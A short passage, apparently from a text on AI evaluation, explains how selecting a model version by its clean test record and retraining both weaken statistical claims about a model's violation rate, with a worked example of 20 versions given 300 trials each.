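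Choosing a model by its test record weakens the result further. Suppose a team trains 20 versions of a model, each with a true violation rate of 1%, and gives each one 300 trials. The chance that at least one version has a clean record is about 63%. If the team deploys that version, the team needs 300 fresh trials before claiming a rate below 1%. Retraining also weakens the result, because the test applies to one set of weights and chance variation in training can change the violation rate considerably, as it did in the A-Lag experiments.
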